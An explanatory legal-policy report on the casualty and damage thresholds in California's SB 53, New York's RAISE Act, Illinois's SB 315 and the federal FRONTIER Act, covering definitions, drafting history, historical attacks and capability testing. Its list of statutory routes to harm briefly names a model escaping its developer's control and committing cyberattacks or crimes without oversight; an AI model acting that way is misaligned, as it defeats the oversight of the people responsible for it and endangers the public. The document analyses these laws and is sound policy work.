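# Casualty Counts and Damage Floors in Frontier AI Laws, and Their Link to Test Scores

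## What a harm-magnitude definition is and which laws use one

Several recent laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models, define the harm they aim to prevent by its size, stated as a number of casualties or a sum of money. Many of the duties in these laws concern only the risk of harm above that size. Such a provision is a harm-magnitude definition, and the smallest harm it counts is its harm floor. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such definitions, and a bill before the United States Congress copies their wording almost exactly.

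California's definition was the first to become law. It is in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act uses the term "catastrophic risk" for a foreseeable and material possibility that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

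A risk is catastrophic under the act only if the incident is large enough and involves the model in one of three ways. The model might give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might escape the control of its developer or user. The act excludes a few risks, including those from information that anyone could already find in much the same form elsewhere.

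The definition describes a risk, so it can apply before anyone has come to harm. Its numbers cover only how severe the incident would be. The statute describes the required likelihood as "foreseeable and material" and gives no percentage. Suppose a developer concludes that its model could help someone release a toxic gas in a building. If the worst realistic outcome is 20 serious injuries, the risk is below the harm floor, however probable it is. If the worst realistic outcome is 200, the risk is above the floor but must still be foreseeable and material to meet the definition.

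### Coverage thresholds, harm floors and capability thresholds

SB 53 uses two other kinds of threshold besides the harm floor, and the three are easy to confuse because they apply to the same companies and models.

| Threshold | What it measures | In SB 53 | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage threshold | The scale of a model's training, or of its developer's business | More than 10^26 training operations; more than $500 million in annual revenue | The legislature |
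| Harm floor | The size of a possible harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The legislature |
| Capability threshold | What a model is able to do | No figure | Each large developer |

The coverage thresholds determine which companies the law covers. A company is a "frontier developer" if it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is one arithmetic step on a computer chip. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about 116 days of continuous running to reach that total. The count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material changes. If a frontier developer and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has the heavier duties.

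Legislators use computing power as a rough guide to which models are the most capable, and revenue as a guide to which companies can afford the paperwork, but neither measures danger. California's legislature acknowledged in one of SB 53's opening findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need further legislation.

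Capability thresholds are more closely tied to danger, but the statute lets the companies set them. A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes, among other things, how it defines and assesses thresholds, which may be tiered, for identifying capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". For instance, one developer could commit to stronger safeguards once a model can guide a person with basic laboratory training through a dangerous procedure. Another could set its threshold earlier, later or in different terms, and both could cite the same statutory definition of the risk they were guarding against.

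California's rules for updating the figures also separate coverage from harm. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" in light of new evidence. The legislature therefore expected the coverage thresholds to go out of date, but it did not include the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains the harm floor, in that review.

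The federal bill follows the same pattern. The "updates to coverage thresholds" subsection of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a Commerce Department official raise the computing, revenue and spending figures by regulation, but that power does not extend to the harm figures of 50 people or $1 billion. The bill calls capability thresholds "risk thresholds" and, like SB 53, would require developers to identify them without specifying where they should lie.

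### What a capability test is

A developer usually has to test a model to find out whether it has reached a capability threshold. A capability test is a set of tasks that an evaluator gives a model under stated conditions, and a rule for grading the results. The test score is the resulting number.

An evaluator might write 200 questions about problems in a virology laboratory, such as a culture that dies, a reading that makes no sense or a reagent that fails, and have specialists agree on the answers beforehand. A model that answers 150 correctly scores 75%. If working virologists average 40% on the same questions, the model does better than they do at this kind of written troubleshooting. If the developer set its capability threshold at the virologists' average, the model has crossed it and the promised safeguards apply.

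A score depends on both the model and the test set-up. The same model might score higher with access to a search engine or with several attempts at each question, and lower if its safety training makes it refuse some questions. Still, another evaluator using the same questions, model and set-up should get a score close to 75%.

### How the definition spread

California's first attempt was state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024). It passed the Assembly on 28 August 2024 and the Senate a day later, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill used the term "critical harm" and set its floor at "mass casualties" or, for some kinds of incident, $500 million of damage. Its main coverage threshold was more than 10^26 training operations and a computing cost above $100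 million, regardless of the developer's revenue.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the act took effect at the start of 2026. By then New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act or RAISE Act, which also used the term "critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed a second bill, S 8828, which repealed and replaced the whole article.

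The replacement text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk, with the same floor, three routes to harm and exclusions. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the original act defined large developers by computing power, and the amendment replaced that with California's $500 million revenue test. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

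Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Illinois became the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act's harm floor and coverage thresholds match California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but only from 1 January 2028 must large developers publish a frontier AI framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the framework requirements. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

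Utah's HB 286 would have used the same two coverage thresholds. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House wrote to the majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it next session.

The European Union's AI Act, which predates the American laws, has no harm floor. Its central term, "systemic risk", refers to serious effects on matters such as public health and safety, without a minimum number of victims or sum in euros. The act does have a coverage threshold of 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American figure. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025.

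### The position in December 2026

Of the three state laws, only California's is in force. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The main uncertainty is whether the federal government will override (pre-empt) them.

The executive branch has tried several times to pre-empt state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court. The order also cut off certain federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. A White House legislative framework followed in March 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal regulation would displace conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. It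 also reports the view of Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, that the administration has no power to pre-empt state law by such means. The article leaves open whether the task force or the commission's theory will produce a court ruling before Congress legislates.

Congress has the power to override state AI laws, and the most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows its referral to two House committees the same day. Section 9(b) of the introduced version would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Risk transparency and incident reporting are the core of all three state laws, and only Illinois also requires audits. *11 AI Bills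 Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as being "federalized" under the bill.

The November elections, in which Democrats won majorities in both houses, changed the bill's direction. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that replaces the original clause with what she calls "floor preemption". The federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. ("Floor" here means a minimum standard of regulation, not the harm floor.) She had not released the full text when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) appeared on 29 November. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

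A bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January lapses, so its sponsors will probably have to start again. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain because the next Congress will face a Republican president. A comprehensive federal statute still did not exist on 2 December, when Keith (2026) reported on a debate between Fiefia, Butler and a technology trade group in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

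The FRONTIER Act as introduced sets its harm floor at the same figures as the state laws, 50 people and $1 billion. Unless the redraft changes those figures, the dispute is over which government imposes duties and how strict those duties are.

### An outcome in the law, a model in the laboratory

All these American definitions describe deaths or property loss in a single real-world incident. A developer deciding whether to release a model has no such incident to examine, but it can run tests on the model.

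SB 1047 was an attempt to link testing directly to the harm definition. It would have required each developer to identify, before training began, a testing procedure to evaluate whether the model posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm, but it did not describe such a procedure. SB 53 and the laws modelled on it call on developers to define thresholds for capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk. That phrase is the only link these laws make between a capability and more than 50 casualties.

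For the imaginary model's 75% score on the virology questions to bear on the harm floor, someone who intended harm would have to get hold of the model and get past its safeguards. The model's answers would have to make a difference to what that person could do in a laboratory, where many of the obstacles are not written down. The person would then have to produce the agent, release it and expose enough people before doctors and public health officials responded. A developer can estimate each of these steps, with more or less evidence, but the test measured none of them. If the model had scored 60% instead, the developer could not tell from the two scores how many fewer casualties to expect, or whether the difference moved the risk across the legal threshold.

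## The casualty counts and dollar floors

The harm floor in the California, New York and Illinois acts is the latest of several versions. By the summer of 2025, after the veto of SB 1047, bills in two states had set the floor at 100 people and $1 billion. California then lowered the number of people to 50.

| Bill or act | Casualties | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, draft of March 2024 | "Mass casualties", for weapons only | At least $500 million of damage, for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and for crimes by an autonomous model |
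| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million of damage, except for weapons |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property |
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property |
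| SB 53, as enacted in September 2025 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of damage to, or loss of, property |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| SB 315, as signed in July 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |

The California Legislature did not define "mass casualties" in SB 1047, so a developer that foresaw 15 deaths could not have determined from the bill whether they amounted to a critical harm. The bill's weapons clause also had no dollar alternative. If someone had used a radiological weapon to make a port unusable, at a cost of $2 billion but with very few people hurt, the cost would not have counted under that clause. The attack might still have qualified under a further clause for "other grave harms" of comparable severity. SB 53 has no such catch-all, but its $1 billion threshold applies to weapons as well,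 so it would cover the port attack directly.

The casualty figure in the enacted laws counts serious injuries as well as deaths, but many summaries, including some by legislative staff, leave out the injuries. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 16 July, opens with a synopsis that describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause "more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage". The synopsis in the committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) and prepared for a hearing on 11 September, gives "more than 50 deaths". Both documents give the full definition, including injuries, a page or two later.

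The shorthand changes the result in ordinary cases. An attack that kills five people and seriously injures 60 is above the floor, even though it causes far fewer than 50 deaths. An attack that kills 20 and seriously injures 31 is also above it, because deaths and serious injuries are counted together and total 51.

The casualty count and the damage floor are alternatives, and nothing in the definition allows a developer or a court to combine them. An incident with 45 serious injuries and $900 million of damage therefore meets neither threshold. The two figures also imply a rate of about $20 million of property damage for each person killed or seriously injured, compared with $10 million in the July 2025 draft. The committee analyses do not discuss this rate, and it is probably an accident of drafting, since the number of people changed and the dollar figure did not.

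### Why these figures

The committee analyses contain very little on why these figures were chosen. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for an April hearing, emphasises that the bill was aimed at very large harms and calls the required level of "potential carnage" substantial. Its discussion of the definition gives no reason for choosing $500 million over $100 million or $5 billion.

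In the same document, Senator Wiener defended the coverage threshold more fully. He explained that the largest models trained by then had probably used about 10^25 operations, and that safety tests had found warning signs in them but no hazardous capabilities. He therefore considered it prudent to begin testing above 10^26. One can disagree with this reasoning, but it connects the threshold to evidence, and the harm floor has no comparable justification.

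The change from 100 to 50 appeared in the amendments that Wiener accepted at the July 2025 committee stage. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection spent several pages explaining those amendments. The amendments added a revenue test to spare smaller startups, delayed mandatory audits until 2030 so that a market of auditors could develop, and shortened the deadline for reporting imminent dangers because the Attorney General might not be the right authority to respond quickly. Staff did not explain the new casualty figure, which appears only in the marked-up text they introduced as containing "various clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments".

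Halving the number of casualties is a substantive change, regardless of the heading it appears under. Staff had defended the old figure of 100 in the same analysis as a "high threshold" under which "only the most dire situations are captured". The corresponding passage in September gives the figure as 50 and omits that defense.

Most of the other changes that summer weakened the bill instead. According to the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators responded to opponents' objections by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropping the audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The casualty figure stayed at 50. It may have been a concession to the bill's supporters, or the industry side may not have thought it worth contesting. The analyses don't support one explanation over the other.

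New York originally chose "100 or more" but replaced that figure with California's 50 when it adopted California's definition in 2026. California's committees gave no reason for choosing 50, which makes the floor difficult to criticise on evidence. If legislators had derived it from, say, the capacity of emergency services or the record of past attacks, a later study could show that they had miscalculated.

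### Inflation and revision

SB 1047 would have raised its $500 million damage floor each year in line with California's consumer price index, starting on 1 January 2026 and rounding to the nearest $100. At 3% annual inflation, the floor would have reached about $672 million after ten years.

Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act has an inflation clause. At the same 3% inflation rate, a fixed floor of $1 billion would be worth about $744 million in today's money after ten years, so the definition will gradually cover smaller losses in real terms without being amended. Inflation doesn't affect the casualty threshold, so the dollar test will become easier to meet relative to the casualty test.

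California's yearly review does not cover the harm definition. Earlier, SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the definition of a covered model by regulation, and the July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer", but under both texts only the legislature could have changed the harm figures.

An amendment would also have to change two California codes. SB 53 puts the full definition, including the figures, in the Business and Professions Code for developers' duties and again in the Labor Code for whistleblower protections. The two versions already differ slightly, since in the text in AGORA only the first defines property as "tangible or intangible". A court would probably read both the same way, but if the legislature lowered the floor in only one code, developers' duties and whistleblower protections would have different thresholds.

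New York has left more room for revision. From 1 January 2028, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must publish an annual report that includes any recommended updates to the article. The office may address any part of the article, so it could propose a different harm floor, but only the legislature could adopt it. The office can also make rules to implement the article and might use them to define some of its undefined terms, although a developer could object that such a rule rewrites the statute.

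### What is a serious injury?

Neither California nor New York defined "serious injury" for the purposes of its AI act. SB 53 uses three terms for injury. The floor refers to "serious injury", the definition of a critical safety incident refers in places to "bodily injury", and the rule on 24-hour warnings refers to "serious physical injury". Legislators usually mean different things when they vary their words. If they did here, "serious injury" could include severe psychological harm, because it omits the word "physical". The variation could equally be the result of loose drafting.

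A court might borrow a definition from criminal law, but the two states' definitions differ. The battery section of California's Penal Code defines "serious bodily injury" as a serious impairment of physical condition, such as loss of consciousness, concussion or broken bones. New York's Penal Law limits "serious physical injury" to injuries that cause death, a substantial risk of death, or lasting disfigurement, ill health or loss of function.

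If a model helped someone arrange a gas leak that knocked out 60 people in a conference hall, and all of them recovered by the next day, there would be 60 serious injuries under California's criminal standard. Under New York's, there might be only a handful, depending on how close each victim came to dying. The same incident could therefore be above the floor in California but not in New York, even though the two states' AI acts use identical words.

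Delayed illness raises a similar problem. If a radiological attack exposes 5,000 people and doctors expect 60 of them to develop cancer over the next 30 years, there may be no serious injuries that day. The definition concerns risk and sets no time limit, so a developer assessing this scenario in advance should probably count the later cancers. It would be much harder for an official to decide, a week after a real attack, whether the harm had passed the floor.

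### What is damage to property?

A burnt-out factory is clearly damaged property. Because the definition covers intangible property, a wiped customer database should count as well, and so should stolen money or digital tokens. SB 53 does not say which date to use when valuing a loss, and tokens worth $1.2 billion when a thief takes them may be worth $800 million a week later. Copied secrets are even harder to assess. A company whose chip designs leak to a rival still has the designs, so it has not lost them in the usual sense, although they may now be worth far less.

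The act does not count a fall in the value of equity, meaning shares and other ownership stakes in companies. Without that exclusion, the floor would be very easy to reach. For a company with a market value of $200 billion, a drop of just over half a percent in the share price erases more than $1 billion, and bad news about a hacked product can easily cause a drop that size. The exclusion, which New York copied, was added late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted it as a recent amendment in September 2025.

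The largest question the drafters left open is whether business interruption counts as damage to, or loss of, property. Suppose a cyberattack stops a manufacturer's plants for a month. The machines are undamaged and engineers restore the data from backups, but the company loses $1.5 billion in sales. It is unclear whether those lost sales would put the attack over the $1 billion floor.

There are reasonable arguments that a company that loses income has lost property under SB 53. A company's right to be paid under existing contracts is intangible property. The drafters also expressly excluded lost share value but not lost income, and courts sometimes infer from one express exclusion that similar items remain covered. SB 53 is also to be construed liberally to achieve its purposes, which supports the same reading.

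The ordinary meaning of the words is against it. Sales that a company hoped to make next month are not yet its property, and commercial insurance usually treats interruption as a separate kind of loss from damage. The drafting history is also unhelpful to anyone who wants lost sales to count. The July draft covered "damage to rights in money or property", and the committee's amendments removed the reference to rights in money, which was the phrase most suited to a purely financial loss. (Staff were slow to catch up. The September analysis uses the new wording where it lists the definitions and the old wording in its commentary.)

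The narrower reading looks more likely. Under it, the cost of repairing systems and recreating data would count, but ordinary lost sales would not. SB 1047 was broader, because its threshold for cyberattacks was $500 million of "damage", with no mention of property. If the narrower reading of SB 53 is correct, legislators doubled the threshold between 2024 and 2025 and also stopped counting a large part of what a cyberattack typically costs.

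### Four past events

Real attacks give a better sense of how high the floor is than hypothetical ones. AI did not cause any of the four below, so the comparison assumes that a model was involved in one of the ways the definition requires, and covers only the attacks' size.

| Event | Casualties | Estimated cost | Above the floor in SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo sarin attack, 1995 | 13 dead at the time, about 5,500 people seen at hospitals | Not needed for the result | Yes |
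| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | 5 dead, 17 others infected | Several hundred million dollars for cleaning buildings | Probably not |
| NotPetya malware, 2017 | None known | More than $10 billion | Probably |
| Jaguar Land Rover hack, 2025 | None known | £1.9 billion, about $2.5 billion | Only if lost production counts |

On 20 March 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo subway trains. Thirteen people died, and a fourteenth victim died in 2020. The deaths alone are far below the floor, so whether the attack meets it depends on the injuries. A commonly cited hospital tally lists 17 patients in critical condition, 37 severe cases and 984 moderate ones, many with disturbed vision. The critical and severe cases total 54, just enough to meet SB 53's floor.

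They would not have met the threshold in the July 2025 draft, because even with all 14 deaths added, the total is 68, well short of 101. A court could have reached 101 only by treating some of the moderate cases as serious injuries. Unless "serious" is read that broadly, one of the best-known chemical attacks on civilians qualifies only because the threshold was changed, without explanation, from 100 to 50. The attack would presumably have counted as a mass-casualty event under SB 1047, although that bill set no number.

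The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 infected 22 people, five of whom died. Even if every infection counts as a serious injury, the total is less than half the floor. The attack also frightened people across the country and closed postal facilities and government offices, some for years, but the casualty test does not count fear or disruption.

The attack could otherwise qualify only through the cost of the damage. Published estimates for decontaminating the buildings run to several hundred million dollars, while an often-repeated FBI figure puts the total damage above $1 billion. Cleaning spores out of a sorting office is fairly clearly the repair of damaged property, but rerouting mail and adding security are not. The lower estimate therefore seems more relevant, and it leaves the attack below the floor. The cost would not have mattered under SB 1047, because its weapons clause counted only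 casualties.

NotPetya was malware that spread from Ukrainian accounting software in June 2017 and made the data on infected computers unrecoverable. The American and British governments attributed it to the Russian military. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion, ten times the current floor, but that total combines destroyed systems with lost business. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers and reported a loss of up to $300 million. If it had bought 45,000 new PCs at $1,000 each, they would have cost $45 million, or 15% of $300 million.

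NotPetya would pass the damage floor if property damage made up a little over a tenth of the White House total for all victims. That is plausible, since the malware permanently destroyed data, and intangible property counts toward the floor. The infections at hundreds of companies would also have to form one incident, a condition the next section discusses.

The hack of the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in September 2025 stopped production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit body that grades cyber incidents, estimated the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion and attributed most of it to lost output at the company and its suppliers. That total is more than twice the floor, but almost none of it is damage in the everyday sense. The legislature left open whether lost production counts as lost property. If it does, the attack was a catastrophe under the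 American definition, but otherwise it may have fallen far short.

### The argument over the height of the floor

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, supported SB 1047 but thought its damage floor was a mistake. In comments that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in April 2024, it called the $500 million figure "remarkably high" and "extremely challenging to practically assess in preliminary testing". A developer can test whether a model helps someone break into a power grid's control system, but it has no comparable way to find out whether the blackout would cost $400 million or $600 million. The institute wanted developers to assess and reduce the risk in either case. It recommended dropping the dollar figure for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, and counting property damage from weapons.

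This was urgent under the version then before the committee. A developer had to decide whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability, and certify any such finding under penalty of perjury. The definition of a hazardous capability included the $500 million line, so a company would have been swearing to something it could not measure. By August 2024 the definition had changed, though not in the way the institute had proposed. It now covered mass casualties from cyberattacks and autonomous crimes as well as from weapons. It kept the $500 million figure and still set no dollar figure for property damage from weapons.

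Another complaint is that the floor excludes harms that AI already causes. In July 2025, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed deepfakes, biased decisions, privacy violations and displaced workers among the risks that have already had real effects. They described mass harm from malicious use or loss of control, which is SB 53's focus, as less established and more speculative. Governor Newsom had objected in his veto of SB 1047 that the bill didn't address whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, doesn't address this either.

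Supporters of a high floor reply that it keeps the law narrow. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, had complained that SB 1047 would make developers guard against "every conceivable harm". With a floor at 50 casualties, a company can concentrate its staff and published framework on a few extreme scenarios instead of describing how it would prevent every scam, libel or faulty medical answer. In related advice, the governor's expert working group on frontier models said policymakers should concentrate on the risks that AI adds to those from older technologies such as search engines. Fraud and libel were common long before chatbots, but amateurs had difficulty getting expert guidance on building a weapon.

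The reply is sound but incomplete, because the floor narrows only the risks that companies must assess. If California cut it to five people, the act would cover no additional companies, and the few it already covers would have more to assess. That would cost them some money, but for businesses with over $500 million in annual revenue, distraction may be the more serious problem, because a framework that covers every harm to five people might treat all of them superficially.

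Harms below the floor can still be unlawful. SB 53's duties add to those in other laws and leave existing remedies in place, so a person injured by an AI system can still sue for negligence. People whose harms fall below the floor miss only the benefit of the planning and disclosure that the act requires before anything goes wrong. Lowering the floor might not extend that benefit to victims of scattered harms, because the act requires the damage to come from a single incident. A million people who each lose $2,000 to AI-written scams lose $2 billion in total, which is twice the floor but does not come from a single incident.

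The institute's objection about measurement is the stronger of the two criticisms, and lowering the floor would not answer it. Estimating whether an attack would cost $50 million is no easier than estimating whether it would cost $500 million. Raising the floor would not help either, though some developers' own safety policies use much larger figures than the statutes do. To meet the objection, a legislature would have to define some dangers by kind, as the institute proposed for attacks on critical infrastructure, and accept that the definition would include some attacks that turn out to be small.

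## Which harms count towards the figure

A disaster can far exceed SB 53's harm floor and still not meet the act's definition of catastrophic risk. In April 1995, a truck bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people. Even if a frontier model had given the bomber expert advice, the attack would almost certainly have fallen outside the definition, because he used a conventional explosive and the act lists only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Besides the amount of harm, the definition sets conditions on how likely the harm is, how much the model contributes to it, what the model does and whether the losses come from one incident.

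SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as first passed had different conditions. The amended RAISE Act uses SB 53's.

| Condition | SB 1047, as passed | RAISE Act, as first passed | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | "Unreasonable risk", in the duties | "Unreasonable risk", in the duties | "Foreseeable and material risk", in the definition |
| Causal link | Caused or materially enabled | Caused or materially enabled, with a special rule for human attackers | Materially contribute |
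| Help with a weapon | Any help that materially enables the harm | Any help that materially enables the harm | "Expert-level assistance" |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | Only as a crime by an unsupervised model | On any target, by an unsupervised model |
| Other crimes by a model | Any that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Same as SB 1047 | Murder, assault, extortion and theft |
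| Evading control | Not a separate route | Not a separate route | A separate route |
| Catch-all | Harms of "comparable severity" | None | None |
| Public information | Excluded if an ordinary person could reasonably get it | Not excluded | Excluded if available in much the same form, other than from an AI model of this kind |
| Grouping of events | A "series of cyberattacks" can count | No rule | "Single incident" |

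### Likelihood

SB 53 sets no percentage for a "foreseeable and material" risk, so developers can read the phrase differently. If two developers each estimate a one-in-1,000 chance per year that their model will contribute to a chemical attack, one could call that risk material and the other immaterial without contradicting the text.

"Foreseeable" probably excludes harm that no reasonable developer could have anticipated, such as an attack that depends on a surprising later discovery. "Material" is harder to interpret, but courts already interpret the word in securities law. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material to investors depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If a court applied this test to SB 53, a one-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths might be material even if the same chance of 51 deaths was not. California's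 courts don't have to use it, though it would suit a law about rare, very severe events.

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act defined the harm and dealt with its likelihood in the developer's duties, which referred to an "unreasonable risk" of that harm. Reasonableness usually involves weighing costs and benefits, so a developer could have defended a small remaining risk by pointing to the model's medical uses or the expense of further precautions. Under SB 53 that defense doesn't affect whether a risk is catastrophic, because a risk can be material even if the benefits justify taking it.

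The spring 2024 draft of SB 1047 was the strictest, because a developer could avoid its main safeguards only by reasonably excluding the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, came close to having one. The developer would have to exclude even a one-in-1,000 chance, which might be too small to be material.

### How much the model must contribute

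SB 53 covers risks that a developer's activities will "materially contribute" to the harm. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act used "caused or materially enabled". The drafters did not define either phrase. In ordinary English, enabling something means making it possible, while contributing to it means only adding to it. If a trained chemist could already make a nerve agent and a model helps him finish in four months instead of six, the model has contributed to the attack, perhaps materially, but he could have carried it out without the model.

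SB 53 is therefore probably broader on this point than the bill Newsom vetoed, although it is narrower in most other ways. A contribution must still be more than trivial. California's standard jury instructions for injury cases describe a "substantial factor" similarly, and a court might borrow from them.

Summaries of the act sometimes lose the distinction between causing harm and contributing to it. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes catastrophic risk as the risk that a developer's use of a model "could cause" the deaths or damage. If a model helps a poisoner, most people would say the poisoner caused the deaths and the model contributed to them, so Goodwin's paraphrase might not cover that case, although the act's wording clearly does.

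New York's legislature originally wrote a special rule for harm by an "intervening human actor", such as a poisoner. As introduced in March, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted such harm only if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely". The version that passed in June, printed under the same title, was stricter. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of them. The harm also counted only if better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated that conduct.

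The word "probable" could have excluded nearly every case of misuse. If a developer releases a model to 100 million people, it is foreseeable that one of them might attempt a chemical attack, but not probable in the sense of more likely than not. Lawyers also use "probable consequence" more loosely, for a result that isn't freakish. A New York court would have had good reason to prefer the looser meaning, since under the stricter one the weapons clause would have covered almost nothing.

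The 2026 amendment removed the rule but kept a clause from the first act under which a large developer may argue that some other person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm. In the amended text from the New York State Senate, that clause has no test for deciding whether the argument succeeds.

The laws also differ on which of the developer's activities can contribute to the harm. SB 53 lists development, storage, use and deployment, so it covers a model stolen from the company's servers and one that does damage before release. New York's bill as introduced included "creation", but the legislature removed the word before passing the bill. After that change, a developer could have argued that harm during training came from creating the model, not from using it.

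SB 53's whistleblower provisions define catastrophic risk more broadly in one respect than the law's main definition does. In the text that AGORA archives, they refer to a "foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model of any size, instead of a "frontier model". An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic risk from a smaller model that the main definition does not cover.

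### Comparing attacks with and without a model

The spring 2024 draft of SB 1047 was more explicit about how much a model had to contribute to a harm. A model had a "hazardous capability" if someone could use it to enable one of the listed harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without a covered model.

To apply this test, a developer would have to compare two attempts at the same attack, one with a covered model and one without. The attackers would need the same skills, money and aims in both, or the comparison would partly measure differences between people. Those without the model could still use search engines, textbooks, hired experts and smaller AI models, but not a rival's covered model, because the draft's baseline was an attack without access to any covered model. A developer therefore couldn't have argued that its model was harmless because a competitor's equally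 powerful one was already on sale.

The developer would also have to choose a measure of difficulty. Suppose a small group without a model needs 24 months and $3 million and has a 2% chance of success. With the model, it needs 18 months and $2.5 million and has a 3% chance. The model raises the chance of success by half but shortens the work by only a quarter and cuts the cost by a sixth. The committee's summary of the draft does not indicate which measure counts or how large a difference is significant.

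The answer also depends on the attacker. A state weapons laboratory might gain almost nothing from a model that greatly improves an amateur's chances. A developer that assessed only the model's help to the laboratory would then find no hazardous capability, even though assessing its help to the amateur might reveal a serious one.

This comparison is still the right one in principle, because it separates what the model adds from what the attacker could do anyway. Researchers call the model's contribution uplift and can measure parts of it in controlled trials, but they cannot stage a mass-casualty attack with and without a model. The developer would therefore have had to infer the difference that mattered under the draft.

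The draft made the task harder by requiring developers to make a first decision before training, when there was no model to test. A developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability at that point had to test for one after training. It also had to allow for capabilities that would appear only after outside experts modified the model, for instance by fine-tuning it on new data. A company planning to publish its model would have had to consider the most dangerous version that others could make from it.

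The hazardous capability test was no longer in the bill by August 2024. SB 53 has no equivalent, but a court deciding whether a model's contribution was material would probably have to make a similar comparison, because a contribution is hard to judge without some idea of what would have happened otherwise.

### The three routes to harm

The weapons route requires "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing one of the listed weapons. Neither SB 1047 nor the first RAISE Act specified how good the help had to be. This phrase is the part of the definition closest to something a developer can test, because an evaluator can give a model and specialists the same problems and compare the results. By that standard, the hypothetical model that outscored working virologists performed at expert level on the questions it was given.

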